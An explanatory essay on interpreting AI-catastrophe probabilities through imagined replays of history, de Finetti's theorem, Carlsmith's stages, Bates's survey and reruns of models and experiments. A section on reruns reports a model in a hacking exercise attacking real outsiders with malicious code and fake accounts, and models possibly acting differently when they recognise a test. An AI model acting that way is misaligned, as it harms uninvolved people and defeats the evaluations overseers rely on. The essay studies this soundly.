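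Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that suit many different estimates. Their later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, deliberately gives no probabilities and recommends resilience, a society's ability to withstand shocks and recover. The Austin ML Journal Club's summary of the essay (2025) lists measures that protect democratic institutions, build the technical skill that defences need, or help whatever path AI takes. A fourth group of measures makes sense only if people keep control of AI, so even this programme relies partly on an assumption about the future. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock argue that governments should preserve as many future choices as they can, and they address readers who already think transformative AI is possible.

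Better monitoring for new diseases would be worth funding even if AI posed no danger, and someone with a p(doom) of 50% would support it too. People with such different estimates would disagree about more drastic measures, such as an international halt to training larger models. If the risk were one in a million, a halt would sacrifice a great deal for almost nothing, but at 10% many people would think it worthwhile. A government that declines to estimate the risk must still decide whether to adopt the halt, and either choice makes sense only for some range of probabilities.

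## What changes from one replay to the next

Suppose two government advisers, Ruth and Omar, both put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 20% but disagree about what would happen if history were replayed many times. Ruth thinks the outcome depends on luck, so each replay has its own 20% chance of catastrophe. Omar thinks it depends entirely on one fact that nobody knows yet, so he is 20% confident that all the replays would end in catastrophe and 80% confident that none would.

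If someone could run 100 replays, Ruth would expect about 20 catastrophes and be about 97% sure of seeing between 12 and 28. Omar would expect either 100 or none. He can still say "20 in 100" to express his credence, but he is certain that the count would not be 20.

### Luck and unknown facts

Some things could easily turn out differently if history started again from today. A treaty might fail by one vote, or an engineer might happen to look at the right log file and notice a fault. Other things would be the same in every replay even though nobody knows them yet, such as the digits of pi that no one has computed.

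Bayesians have disagreed about whether such facts can have probabilities at all. In 1961 the statistician Harold Jeffreys considered the 10,000th digit of e, another endless decimal. Nobody knew the digit, but Jeffreys denied that the probability of a 5 was therefore 0.1, because the rules of mathematics already made a 5 either certain or impossible. De Finetti took the opposite view in the preface to the 1974 edition of his *Theory of Probability*. He wrote that it makes no difference to someone forecasting the digits in a table whether they are random or are the 2,001st to 3,000th digits of pi, and that only the forecaster's uncertainty matters. The psychologist Eric-Jan Wagenmakers sides with de Finetti in *PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST (Part III)*, a post on Bayesian Spectacles, and asks why Jeffreys would insist on taking the rules of mathematics into account for a digit but not the laws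 of physics for a coin toss.

De Finetti is right about credences. Someone who hasn't calculated the digit has no reason to favour any of the ten possibilities, so 0.1 is a sensible price for a bet on a 5. But the digit is the same in every replay, so it can't be a 5 in only 10 of 100 replays.

The difficulty of aligning AI may be partly the same in every replay. Suppose today's training methods always produce systems that turn against their makers once they are capable enough. Then this happens in every replay in which companies keep using those methods, though luck could still decide whether anyone notices in time and changes the methods. If the replays instead begin in 1956, when AI research began, they might lead to quite different kinds of AI, so the difficulty of aligning it could vary from one replay to the next.

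If the first replay ended in catastrophe, Ruth would still put the chance of catastrophe in the next one at 20%, since she already believed that was the chance and bad luck doesn't change it. Omar would put it at 100%. If the first replay ended well, Ruth would still say 20% and Omar would say 0%.

Over three separate replays, Ruth's probability of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.8³ = 48.8%. Omar's is 20%, because he thinks all three must end the same way. Both expect 0.6 catastrophes on average, but Omar thinks there will be either three or none.

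Three companies each building a superhuman system by the same methods could resemble three replays of history. If each system independently has a 20% chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one escapes is about 49%. If there is instead a 20% chance that the methods have a flaw that makes all three systems escape, the chance that at least one escapes is 20%, and one safe system would be excellent evidence that the other two are safe.

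### De Finetti's theorem

De Finetti showed how to describe Ruth's and Omar's opinions in the same terms. He started from exchangeability, the idea a teacher used to give each student in a group the same probability of failing an exam. A person treats a series of trials as exchangeable if the order of the results doesn't affect the probability they give the series. In Dawid's coin-toss example, the sequence HHTTHTH is as probable as HTHHTHT because both have four heads and three tails.

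Replays fit this condition well because they don't happen one after another, so a forecaster has no more reason to expect a catastrophe in the 7th replay than in the 70th.

De Finetti proved that if someone treats an endless series of yes-or-no trials as exchangeable, their credences are exactly those of a person watching repeated flips of a coin with an unknown but fixed bias, as Fritz, Gonda and Perrone (2021) explain in *De Finetti's Theorem in Categorical Probability*. For replays, the bias is θ, the replay frequency. *An elementary proof of de Finetti's Theorem* (2018) gives the formal version. There is a probability distribution μ (mu) over the numbers from 0 to 1 such that the probability of any particular series of n results, k of which are catastrophes, is

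P = ∫₀¹ θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dμ(θ)

The distribution μ describes how the person spreads their credence over the possible values of θ. For each value, θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ is the probability of the series if θ has that value, and the integral averages these probabilities, giving more weight to the values the person finds more credible. For a single replay that ends in catastrophe, n and k are both 1, and the formula becomes

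P(catastrophe) = ∫₀¹ θ dμ(θ) = the average of θ

A person's credence in a one-off event is therefore the average of the replay frequencies they think possible, weighted by their credence in each. Ruth puts all her credence on θ = 0.2. Omar puts 80% on θ = 0 and 20% on θ = 1, which also averages 0.2. They differ on the probability that two replays both end in catastrophe. This is the average of θ², which is 0.04 for Ruth and 0.2 for Omar.

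This makes replays coherent for a Bayesian and answers some of the objections to the frequentist version. De Finetti wrote that "PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST" and compared belief in objective probabilities to belief in fairies and witches. He saw θ as a way of organising an opinion, and thought expectations about long-run frequencies came from that opinion too. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023) points out that anyone who treats an endless series as exchangeable must expect the share of each result to settle towards a limit.

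Hájek's objection that the limiting frequency depends on the order of the trials is also much weaker here. Someone could list nine survivals after every extinction only if they already knew how each replay ends. A forecaster who treats the replays as exchangeable expects the same limit from any list made without knowing the outcomes.

The theorem requires an endless series of trials. *A Third Information-Theoretic Approach to Finite de Finetti Theorems* (2023) gives a counterexample with two. Suppose you know that exactly one of two trials will succeed, and each is equally likely to be the one. The order doesn't matter, so the trials are exchangeable, but no coin behaves like this, because θ would have to be 0 to rule out two heads and 1 to rule out two tails.

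Taking "20 in 100" literally creates the same problem. If exactly 20 of 100 replays ended in catastrophe and the first one did, 19 of the other 99 would too, so the probability for the next replay would fall from 20% to 19.2%. A catastrophe in one replay shouldn't lower the probability in the next, which is another reason not to take the phrase literally.

Another objection is that reasonable people don't treat trials as exchangeable. In *De Finetti's theorem without symmetries?*, Schwarz imagines a sequence of 20 results that alternates perfectly between heads and tails, ending in tails. Schwarz would expect heads next, because the alternation might be a rule, but exchangeability requires treating the sequence like any other ordering of ten heads and ten tails. Schwarz tentatively suggests setting aside a list of simple patterns and applying the theorem to whatever remains. The problem is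 serious for coins and for real events that follow one another, but much smaller for replays, because they have no order in which results could alternate.

### When the chance is unknown

De Finetti thought chances were only opinions, but people who believe in real chances can reach the same average. The philosopher David Lewis proposed in 1980 that a rational person's credence should match the chance when they know it. He called this the Principal Principle, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a simplified version:

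C(A | ch(A) = x) = x

Here C is the credence a person starts with, before gathering any evidence, and ch(A) is the chance of the event A. If you learn only that a coin has a 30% chance of landing heads, your credence in heads should be 0.3. The exception is when you have evidence that bears on the result but not on the chance, which Lewis called inadmissible evidence. If you somehow know that a fair coin will land heads, your credence in heads should be 1, even though the chance is 1/2.

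If you don't know the chance, you should average over the possibilities. Suppose you think the chance of an AI catastrophe is equally likely to be 1% or 39%. Your credence should be 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 39% = 20%, the same as Ruth's and Omar's.

Most people's opinions are somewhere between Ruth's and Omar's. Mei, a third adviser, thinks both luck and unknown facts matter. She might describe her opinion with a beta distribution, a family of curves that statisticians use for unknown shares. The curve Beta(a, b) gives each value of θ a weight proportional to θᵃ⁻¹(1 − θ)ᵇ⁻¹, and its average is a/(a + b). Mei's curve is Beta(2, 8), so her average is 20%. She thinks values near 12.5% are the most probable, but about 90% of her credence is spread between 4% and 43%.

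Mei can update by adding 1 to a for each replay that ends in catastrophe and 1 to b for each one that doesn't. Her distribution becomes Beta(3, 8), with an average of 3/11 (about 0.27), after one catastrophe, or Beta(2, 9), with an average of 2/11 (about 0.18), after one replay without a catastrophe. Laplace's rule is the same calculation starting from Beta(1, 1).

| Adviser | What they believe about θ | Credence now | After one catastrophe | After one good ending | At least one catastrophe in three replays |
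|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | Exactly 0.2 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 48.8% |
| Mei | Beta(2, 8) | 20% | 27% | 18% | 45.5% |
| Omar | 0 or 1 | 20% | 100% | 0% | 20% |

The more replays Mei could watch, the less her starting opinion would matter. If 30 of 100 ended in catastrophe, she would reach Beta(32, 78), with an average of 29% and about 95% of her credence between 21% and 38%. As *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* explains, under mild conditions a person's credence about θ concentrates around the observed frequency as they see more replays. But Mei would learn very little about θ from watching a single history.

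The advisers' disagreement could affect the government's plans. If Omar is right, research that reveals the unknown fact is extremely valuable, because the government could halt AI development if the news is bad and proceed safely if it is good. If Ruth is right, there is no such fact, and the government can lower the risk only by changing something, for example by making companies add safeguards.

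### Possible worlds and quantum branches

People who discuss AI risk often talk about "worlds where alignment is easy" and "worlds where alignment is hard". These worlds are possibilities that the speaker can't yet rule out, and only one of them is real.

Readers sometimes confuse the imagined replays with the branches in the many-worlds interpretation of quantum physics, in which every possible result of a quantum event happens, each in its own branch of the universe. The branches that split off from now on would be the nearest thing to real replays, but a fixed fact would be the same in all of them. If a computer program has a mistake that makes it print 62 when the answer is 57, it will print 62 in practically every branch. Likewise, if today's training methods have a fatal flaw, they will have it in every branch.

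A 20% credence in catastrophe therefore doesn't imply that people survive in 80% of branches. Omar thinks they survive in all of them or none. How much branches differ also depends on when they split. Tiny physical differences fifty years ago could have changed who was born, and so who runs today's AI companies. Differences that began this morning have had much less time to grow.

*Splitting the timeline as an extinction risk intervention*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, illustrates the distinction with deliberately unrealistic numbers. Suppose a country must decide whether to speed up AI research. One choice leads to a 98% probability of catastrophe and the other to none, but nobody knows which is which. If the country decides by flipping an ordinary coin that lands the same way in every branch, the probability of catastrophe is 49%, and either nearly every branch is lost or all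 of them are safe.

The country could instead use a quantum device that produces two equal branches, one for each choice. Someone about to use the device still faces a 49% probability of catastrophe, but one of the two branches is now certain to be safe. This makes θ exactly 0.49 instead of either 0 or 0.98, so the probability that at least 40% of future branches survive rises from 50% to 100%.

A forecaster who thinks there is only one universe can use imagined replays and de Finetti's theorem in the same way as one who accepts the many-worlds interpretation.

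### Carlsmith's stages

A forecaster can make the sources of uncertainty easier to see by splitting a forecast into steps. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gave rough credences to six claims about the period up to 2070, each on the assumption that the earlier ones are true:

- People will be able to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at powerful tasks, make plans, and understand how to gain power over people (65%).
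- There will be strong incentives to build them (80%).
- Building systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways will be much harder than building ones that would, but that still look attractive to use (40%).
- Some of the systems will seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
- This will grow until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
- That loss will be an existential catastrophe (95%).

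Multiplying the probabilities of the six steps gives about 5%. Carlsmith called this figure unstable, and by May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10%. Using low and high estimates for the steps gave results from about 1% to about 40%.

Carlsmith also listed ways such a calculation can mislead. People may not fully imagine a world where the earlier claims have come true. They may hesitate to give any claim a very high probability, so each extra claim lowers the total. A catastrophe could also happen without all six claims being true, so the product is a minimum for the probability of this kind of catastrophe. As a check, Carlsmith rewrote the argument with only three claims, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%.

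The third claim, about how hard alignment is, seems closest to a fixed fact, while the fourth and fifth depend more on luck and on how people react. If we simplify by treating only the third as fixed and the rest as luck, Carlsmith's 5% would mean a 60% credence that θ is 0 and a 40% credence that it is about 13%, since 0.4 × 13% is about 5%.

### Bates's 1.6%

Alex Bates, a health economist, used a version of these stages in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* to argue that people overestimate the risk. The essay won a $25,000 third prize in a contest run by the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, according to *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*.

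Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom described themselves as experts to some degree. The survey assumed that people will build AGI, so it left out Carlsmith's first step. It also added a step to exclude cases in which someone deliberately orders an AI to do something catastrophic. The respondents' averages were mostly higher than Carlsmith's figures:

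| Step | Carlsmith | Bates's survey |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems | 65% | assumed |
| Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 97.2% |
| Safe systems much harder to build | 40% | 72.8% |
| Nobody orders an AI to cause a catastrophe | not included | 62.5% |
| Systems get into a position to do great damage | 65% | 85.1% |
| Humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 57.0% |
| The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 87.2% |
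| Product | 5% | 18.7% |

The wording of the steps differs slightly between the two columns. In the row about great damage, for instance, Carlsmith required the damage to happen, while Bates asked only whether AI would have the power to cause it.

Bates then borrowed a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used in 2018 to study why we see no sign of alien civilisations. A computer picked one respondent's answer at random for each step, multiplied the six answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. Bates treated each product as the risk in one world we might be living in. The risk was below 3% in about half of these worlds and 50% or more in about 5% of them. Bates summarised the results with a geometric mean, which was 1.6%, less than a tenth of the 18.7% from the simple multiplication.

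Bates says the fall happens because low answers pull a product down more than high answers can pull it up. Multiplying four answers of 60% by one of 10% gives about 1.3%, and a further answer, of 100%, would not raise it.

One reader objected to the geometric mean with an example of two coins. You toss a fair coin, A. If it lands heads, you toss a coin B that lands heads 99% of the time. If A lands tails, you toss a coin B that lands heads 1% of the time. Before either toss, the probability that B lands heads is 50%, the ordinary average of 99% and 1%. The geometric mean is √(0.99 × 0.01), or about 9.9%. It is also about 9.9% for tails, so the two probabilities add up to about 20%, although B must land either heads or tails. Anyone who bet at those prices would be open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens.

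Bates replied that the calculation used odds, not probabilities. The odds on heads are 99 to 1 for one coin and 1 to 99 for the other, and their geometric mean is 1 to 1, or 50%, which is correct. But this works only because the example is symmetrical. If the two possible coins instead land heads 1% and 49% of the time, the ordinary average is 25%, and B would land heads about a quarter of the time if you repeated the whole procedure many times. The geometric mean of the odds gives about 9%. Someone who believed that figure would turn down a bet on heads that risks $20 to win $80, although the bet gains $5 on average.

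The 1.6% has the same problem. If 5% of the possible worlds have a risk of 50% or more, those worlds alone add at least 2.5 percentage points to the credence. By de Finetti's theorem, the credence has to be the ordinary average of the risks, which is about 9.7% for Bates's 5,000 worlds.

High and low probabilities cancel out in the ordinary average if the steps are independent. Suppose each of two steps has a probability that is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. The four possible products are 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%, which average 25%, the same as 50% times 50%. Bates is right that most worlds can be safer than the average, since three of the four are below 10%, but the 81% world raises the average to 25%.

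Bates accepted that the ordinary average might be the better choice for a bet, but cared more about the spread, because an average may not describe any actual case. For example, people have slightly fewer than two legs on average, but nobody has that number. Bates would prepare one plan for a low-risk world and another for a high-risk one, and spend more on finding out which one we live in. This is good advice if the spread comes from facts that research could reveal, as in Omar's case.

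The spread depends on treating the steps as independent, and Bates admits that the method is very sensitive to this. In the two-step example, if both steps are always 10% or both 90%, perhaps because the same flaw in AI systems affects both, the only possible products are 1% and 81%, and the average rises from 25% to 41%. Choosing each answer separately from a random respondent removes any such link and produces combinations of opinions that perhaps nobody holds.

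A geometric mean of odds is more reasonable for combining several people's estimates of the same probability, and some forecasters recommend it for that. But Bates's 5,000 products can't be both a collection of opinions and a list of possible worlds with their risks. A respondent who gave 60% for a step might have meant that luck would decide it, as Ruth did, or that they were 60% sure of a fact, as Omar was. Bates's calculation treats both answers as a world in which the step has a 60% chance. Some respondents told Bates that their credence had two separate peaks, but the form couldn't record this.

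## How far replays can really be run

A computer generated Bates's 5,000 worlds by recombining survey answers, and none of them took place. Some processes can actually be rerun. Meteorologists rerun the weather inside a computer, biologists thaw frozen bacteria and let them evolve again, and AI researchers repeatedly start the same model from one saved state. These reruns give frequentists the repeated cases they require, because someone can count how often the event happens.

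### Winters that never happened

In the winter of 2013–14 a series of storms flooded the Thames valley, and the clean-up cost more than £1 billion. South-east England had the most rain on record. The climate scientist Len Shaffrey pointed out in a comment for the Science Media Centre that British rainfall records cover only about 200 years. They therefore contain few extreme winters to count.

Thompson, Dunstone and colleagues (2017), in *High risk of unprecedented UK rainfall in the current climate*, counted simulated winters. They ran a climate model of the years 1981 to 2015 hundreds of times, according to the Royal Meteorological Society's *High risk of 'unprecedented' winter rainfall*. Every run uses the same physics but starts from a slightly different state of the atmosphere and oceans. These small differences grow until storms arrive in different weeks and places.

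Thompson and colleagues found that south-east England has a 7% chance each winter of at least one month wetter than its record. The chance that at least one region breaks its record is 34% when several other parts of England and Wales are included. If winters are independent, these figures imply a 52% chance of a new record in the south-east within ten years, and a 98% chance of one in at least one of the regions. The Met Office's *High risk of unprecedented rainfall* reports that the government used the method in its national review of flood defences.

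All of these winters were simulated, so the count is only as accurate as the model. But meteorologists can compare the model's ordinary winters with dozens of real ones, and they test its physics against the weather every day. Nobody has a similar record for testing a model of how AI development turns out.

### Regrowing bacteria

In 1989 the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould asked what would happen if we could replay the tape of life, and thought that quite different creatures would evolve. Biologists call this dependence on history contingency. *Phenotypic and Genotypic Adaptation of Escherichia coli to Thermal Stress* separates two meanings of the word. One is that the same starting state can lead to different outcomes, and the other is that the outcome depends on the starting state.

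The biologist Richard Lenski began an experiment in 1988 that can test both. He put the same strain of the bacterium *E. coli* into twelve flasks and let each population evolve separately. The liquid in the flasks contained citrate, which the bacteria could not feed on. After 15 years, one population evolved the ability to do so. *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) reports that after 30 years it was still the only one of the twelve that had.

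The observed replay frequency is one in twelve, but that doesn't explain why the trait is so rare. The bacteria might have needed a single, extremely improbable mutation that could have happened at any time, or they might have first needed an earlier mutation that made the final step easier. Lenski's team had frozen samples of each population at regular intervals, so in 2008 Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski could thaw bacteria from different dates and let them evolve again. If the first explanation were right, the date of the sample shouldn't affect how often the trait evolved.

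The results depended heavily on the date of the sample. Samples from the first 15,000 generations produced no citrate-users among trillions of cells, while some later samples evolved the trait again. The team concluded that a preparatory mutation had appeared by about generation 20,000, so the replay frequency had risen more than 10,000 generations before any of the bacteria could grow on citrate. AI risk forecasters can't rule out a hidden step of this kind, and they have no frozen samples of the world in 2016 to compare with today's.

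In *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, Minnich and Hovde, critics of Lenski's interpretation, argue that the result depends on the choice of strain. Lenski's strain lacks a working copy of a key gene. They think that if the experiment had started with another common laboratory strain, all twelve populations would probably have evolved the trait quickly. If they are right, the one-in-twelve frequency applies to one strain of *E. coli*, not to the species.

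### Running an AI model again

AI models are even easier to rerun. A trained model is a file of numbers, so a developer can load identical copies and give them all the same text. The copies produce different replies because the software chooses each word partly at random.

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise. The model had to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. It had a live internet connection, and its cyber safeguards were switched off. In 9 of the 43 runs it took actions outside the exercise that affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to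 accept it.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues reran that episode for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). During long tasks, software regularly replaces the record of a model's work with a summary, and the model continues from there. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and removed wording that misleadingly described real people as simulated. They then made nine versions by adding 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, and ran each version 25 times. Another AI model simulated the internet, so no run could reach a real person.

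The added statements did not change how often Mythos 5 attacked, but they did change its answers when the researchers stopped and asked it directly. With about four statements in the summary, it already answered more than half the time that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. The researchers also tested an explicit instruction not to attack, and wrote 100 other simulated exercises to see whether the behaviour was specific to this one.

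| Where Mythos 5's runs began | What the researchers counted | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the original exercise | Unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations | 9 of 43 (21%) |
| Just before the malicious submission, with all 16 statements | Continuing the attack | 25 of 25 (100%) |
| The same point, with a "DO NOT ATTACK" section as well | Continuing the attack | 3 of 25 (12%) |
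| 100 other simulated exercises, five runs each | Trying to deliver malicious code to an outsider | 60% of 500 |

No row gives the overall probability that Mythos 5 attacks people. The second row starts from a run that had already gone wrong, so it doesn't measure how often runs go wrong in the first place. Some samples are also small. If the model continued the attack 95% of the time, there would still be about a 28% chance that all 25 runs ended in an attack. Three attacks in 25 runs are compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 31%.

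The rate also changed quickly from one model to the next. In the 100 exercises, Anthropic's later Mythos 5.1 tried to deliver malicious code in 0.3% of runs and its Opus 5.5 in none, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in 32%. The newer Anthropic models may behave better, or they may be better at recognising a test. Their written reasoning mentioned a possible alignment test much more often than Mythos 5's, which did so in 2% of runs. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning described the results it was receiving as fabricated. Bacteria grow the same way whether or not anyone is studying them, but an AI model may act differently when its inputs look like a test, and then the reruns don't measure how it would act in a real situation.

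### From a thousand requests to a hundred thousand

Twenty-five runs are too few to reveal a failure that happens once in a million requests. With a small model, researchers can do enough runs to find one. *PosteriorBench* (2026) collected 50 million replies to each of 20 prompts, a billion in all, to find rare behaviours such as swearing or switching language. This would be very expensive for a large model, and a company may need to know about failures among billions of requests a day.

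In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the rates of such failures from much smaller tests. They start from the probability p that a particular request produces a bad reply. If a model refuses a request 999 times in 1,000, p is 0.1%. Most requests have a tiny p, and much of the danger comes from the few with the highest values, so the researchers predict the highest p in a much larger collection of requests.

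They convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. Let S(ψ) be the share of requests that score above ψ. A branch of statistics called extreme value theory suggests that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of S follows a straight line:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

The researchers estimate a and b from the ten highest scores in the test. A score that only one request in n exceeds has S = 1/n, so its value is

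ψ(n) = −(log n + b) / a

(The paper prints a minus sign before b in this last line, which doesn't follow from the line before it.) Since a is negative, each tenfold increase in n raises the score by the same amount, so −log p shrinks by the same factor each time. Suppose the worst request in 100 has a p of 0.1% and the worst in 1,000 has a p of 1%. Then −log p falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. It falls by another third to 3.1 for the worst request in 10,000, which is a p of 4.6%, and by another third to 2.0 for the worst in 100,000, which is a p of about 13%.

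Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to predict the worst among 10,000 to 90,000. The predictions were wrong by a factor of about 50 on average, compared with about 250 for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Yet 72% of the predictions were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. The share within a factor of ten rose to 86% when the method used 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000.

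The worst request isn't the only danger. The probability of at least one bad reply to n requests is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

If 100,000 requests each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting a bad reply, the probability of at least one bad reply is about 63%. When the researchers estimated this combined risk starting from 1,000 requests, they were off by a factor of about 20 on average. In a separate test with multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, their predictions of the highest probability of a bad answer were off by about 5 percentage points on average.

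These forecasts of things nobody had yet seen are useful, but they extrapolate by a factor of at most 1,000. They also assume that the requests a model receives after release are like those in the test, but people who want dangerous instructions will change their requests when the first ones fail.

A company can also check its forecasts against what happens after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real conversations between users and older OpenAI models and had a newer model write the next reply. They compared the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies with the rates after release. The predictions were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, for a behaviour whose real rate was 35.2. On average, the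 method was no more accurate than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the model before it, though it did better where rates had changed a lot. It also misses very rare failures, since a million simulated conversations have only about a 10% chance of including a failure that happens once in 10 million.

### How much of AI risk reruns can reach

Even if AISI knew exactly how often Mythos 5 attacks outsiders in every possible hacking exercise, a forecaster would still need to know whether companies will give such a model access to important systems, whether their staff will notice an attack, and what governments will do after the first serious one. Nobody can rerun a company or a government to answer these questions.

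Reruns are therefore most useful for the fourth of Carlsmith's six steps, whether AI systems will seek power in harmful ways. They provide some evidence about the third, how hard it is to build systems that don't, but almost none about the first, whether people can build much more powerful systems, or the fifth, whether humanity fails to stop them. Even for the fourth step, reruns are limited because the systems that worry forecasters most don't exist yet, and the gap between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 shows that one model's rate may be a poor guide to its successor's.

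### Wargames and Monte Carlo runs

People sometimes call two other exercises replays, and both seem to reach the parts of history that reruns can't.

In a wargame, players take the roles of ministers, generals or company heads, and a rulebook or an umpire decides what follows from their choices. Different groups can play the same game many times. Facilitators have run Intelligence Rising, a game about states and companies competing to build advanced AI, more than 40 times.

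Suppose 12 of 40 such games ended in catastrophe. That 30% would depend partly on the players and partly on the rules. If the rules say that a company that skips safety tests loses control of its AI on a die roll of 1 or 2, the designers chose that one-in-three risk. But how often the players skip the tests is evidence about how people behave in a race, though weak evidence about heads of state, since volunteers have much less to lose and may take risks that a president wouldn't.

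A Monte Carlo run involves no players. Like Bates's calculation, it repeatedly combines values that a computer picks at random, usually from ranges the forecaster has entered. Weather models also work out the consequences of their inputs, but meteorologists put in physics that they have tested on real weather, while AI risk forecasters usually put in credences.

Suppose a forecaster thinks a catastrophe needs two independent steps. The first has a probability somewhere between 20% and 80%, and the second between 10% and 50%, with every value in each range equally likely. The average risk is 50% × 30% = 15%. A simulation with 100 runs might give anything from about 8% to 22%, while one with a million runs will give almost exactly 15%. The extra runs make the arithmetic more precise but add no evidence about AI. If the second step really has a probability of 2%, the true risk is nearer 1%,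 but the larger simulation will still give 15%.

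## How the wording of the question moves the estimate

A simulation only combines the probabilities a forecaster enters, so its result depends on how the forecaster arrived at them. One forecaster may ask "How likely is it that AI causes a catastrophe?" and another "In how many of 100 replays does AI cause a catastrophe?" Both are questions about the same credence, but people may answer them differently. Psychologists have studied similar changes of wording with quizzes, basketball games and students' plans, where they can check the answers.

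### Counting correct answers

The best evidence for counting comes from *Probabilistic Mental Models* (1991), in which Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting gave 80 students at the University of Konstanz a quiz of questions with two possible answers, such as whether the zip was invented before or after 1920. After each answer, the students rated their confidence that it was correct, from 50% to 100%. After every 50 questions, they estimated how many of the 50 they had got right.

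The students were overconfident about single answers but not about how many they got right. On 50 general-knowledge questions, their average confidence was 66.7%, but only 52.9% of their answers were correct. When they estimated their scores, their estimates were on average only about one answer too low.

The students also answered 300 questions about which of two West German cities had more inhabitants. The researchers had drawn the cities at random from all 65 with more than 100,000 people, whereas quiz writers tend to pick questions that mislead people. On these questions the pattern reversed, and the counts were much too low:

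| Questions | Correct, out of 50 | Score implied by average confidence | Students' own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, chosen by quiz writers | 26 | 33 | 25 |
| Cities, chosen at random | 36 | 35 | 27 |

The students did much better on the city questions, but their estimates of their scores hardly changed. They seem to have expected to get about half the answers right in any quiz, which happened to be correct for the general-knowledge questions.

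Gigerenzer and colleagues explain the effect of wording with reference classes. Someone judging which of two German cities is larger thinks about German cities and looks for a clue, such as whether only one has a team in the top football league. The city with the team was larger in 91% of such pairs. Someone estimating their score on a quiz thinks about earlier quizzes instead. Either judgment will be accurate if the questions are typical of the class the person has in mind, and Gigerenzer and colleagues deny that estimates of counts are better calibrated in general.

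In a second experiment, researchers told 97 new students that percentages are frequencies, so X% of the answers given a probability of X% should be correct. The students were still overconfident about single answers to the general-knowledge questions. Later, 67 of them estimated that fewer than 100% of the answers they had marked as certain were right. Most explained that they had been sure of each answer but knew that a few would be wrong, without knowing which.

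In *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear* (1991), Gigerenzer argues that many supposed errors of reasoning come from confusing single cases with frequencies, and disappear when researchers keep the two apart. Even if that is right about students estimating their quiz scores, it is little help with replays. Students have taken many quizzes and have just answered the questions, whereas forecasters estimating how many replays end in catastrophe have never seen the outcome of a replay.

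### Counting future successes

Griffin and Buehler (1999), in *Frequency, probability, and prediction*, tested whether asking people for frequencies instead of probabilities corrects three errors: the planning fallacy (expecting to finish projects sooner than they do), overconfidence about general knowledge, and neglect of base rates.

To study the planning fallacy, Griffin and Buehler used students' real projects and compared probabilities for particular projects with predictions of how many projects in a set would succeed. When different students made the two kinds of prediction, the results differed little, and both were too optimistic and poor predictors of what happened. When the same students made both, their predicted counts were significantly more cautious than their single-project probabilities, but still too optimistic. After studying all three errors, Griffin and Buehler concluded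 that predictions for sets of events are no more accurate than probabilities for individual ones.

This work is closer to AI forecasting than the quiz, because the students were predicting the future instead of marking answers they had already given. It is also a fairer test of whether counting improves a forecast, since it compared the counts with real outcomes in several kinds of task. The planning studies suggest a reason to ask the same person for both a probability and a count. If a forecaster puts the probability of a catastrophe at 10% but finds it in only 3 of 100 imagined replays, their opinion is less settled than either figure suggests, though the mismatch doesn't show which figure is better.

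### Events that seem random and events that seem knowable

The imaginary adviser Ruth thinks luck will decide whether AI causes a catastrophe, while Omar thinks an unknown fact has already decided it. Psychologists have found that people without training in probability make a similar distinction between sources of uncertainty. The psychologists call uncertainty epistemic when it concerns something a person could in principle know, and aleatory when it comes from chance.

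Fox and Ülkümen (2011) use the American raid on Osama bin Laden's compound to illustrate the difference between uncertainty due to missing knowledge and uncertainty due to chance. Whether bin Laden was there was mainly a question of knowledge, while whether the raid would succeed also depended on luck. *Two Dimensions of Subjective Uncertainty* (Ülkümen, Fox and Malle, 2016) describes how this difference affects the way people talk. People tend to say they are "pretty sure" that Sacramento is the capital of California, but that there is a "good chance" they will win a hand of blackjack.

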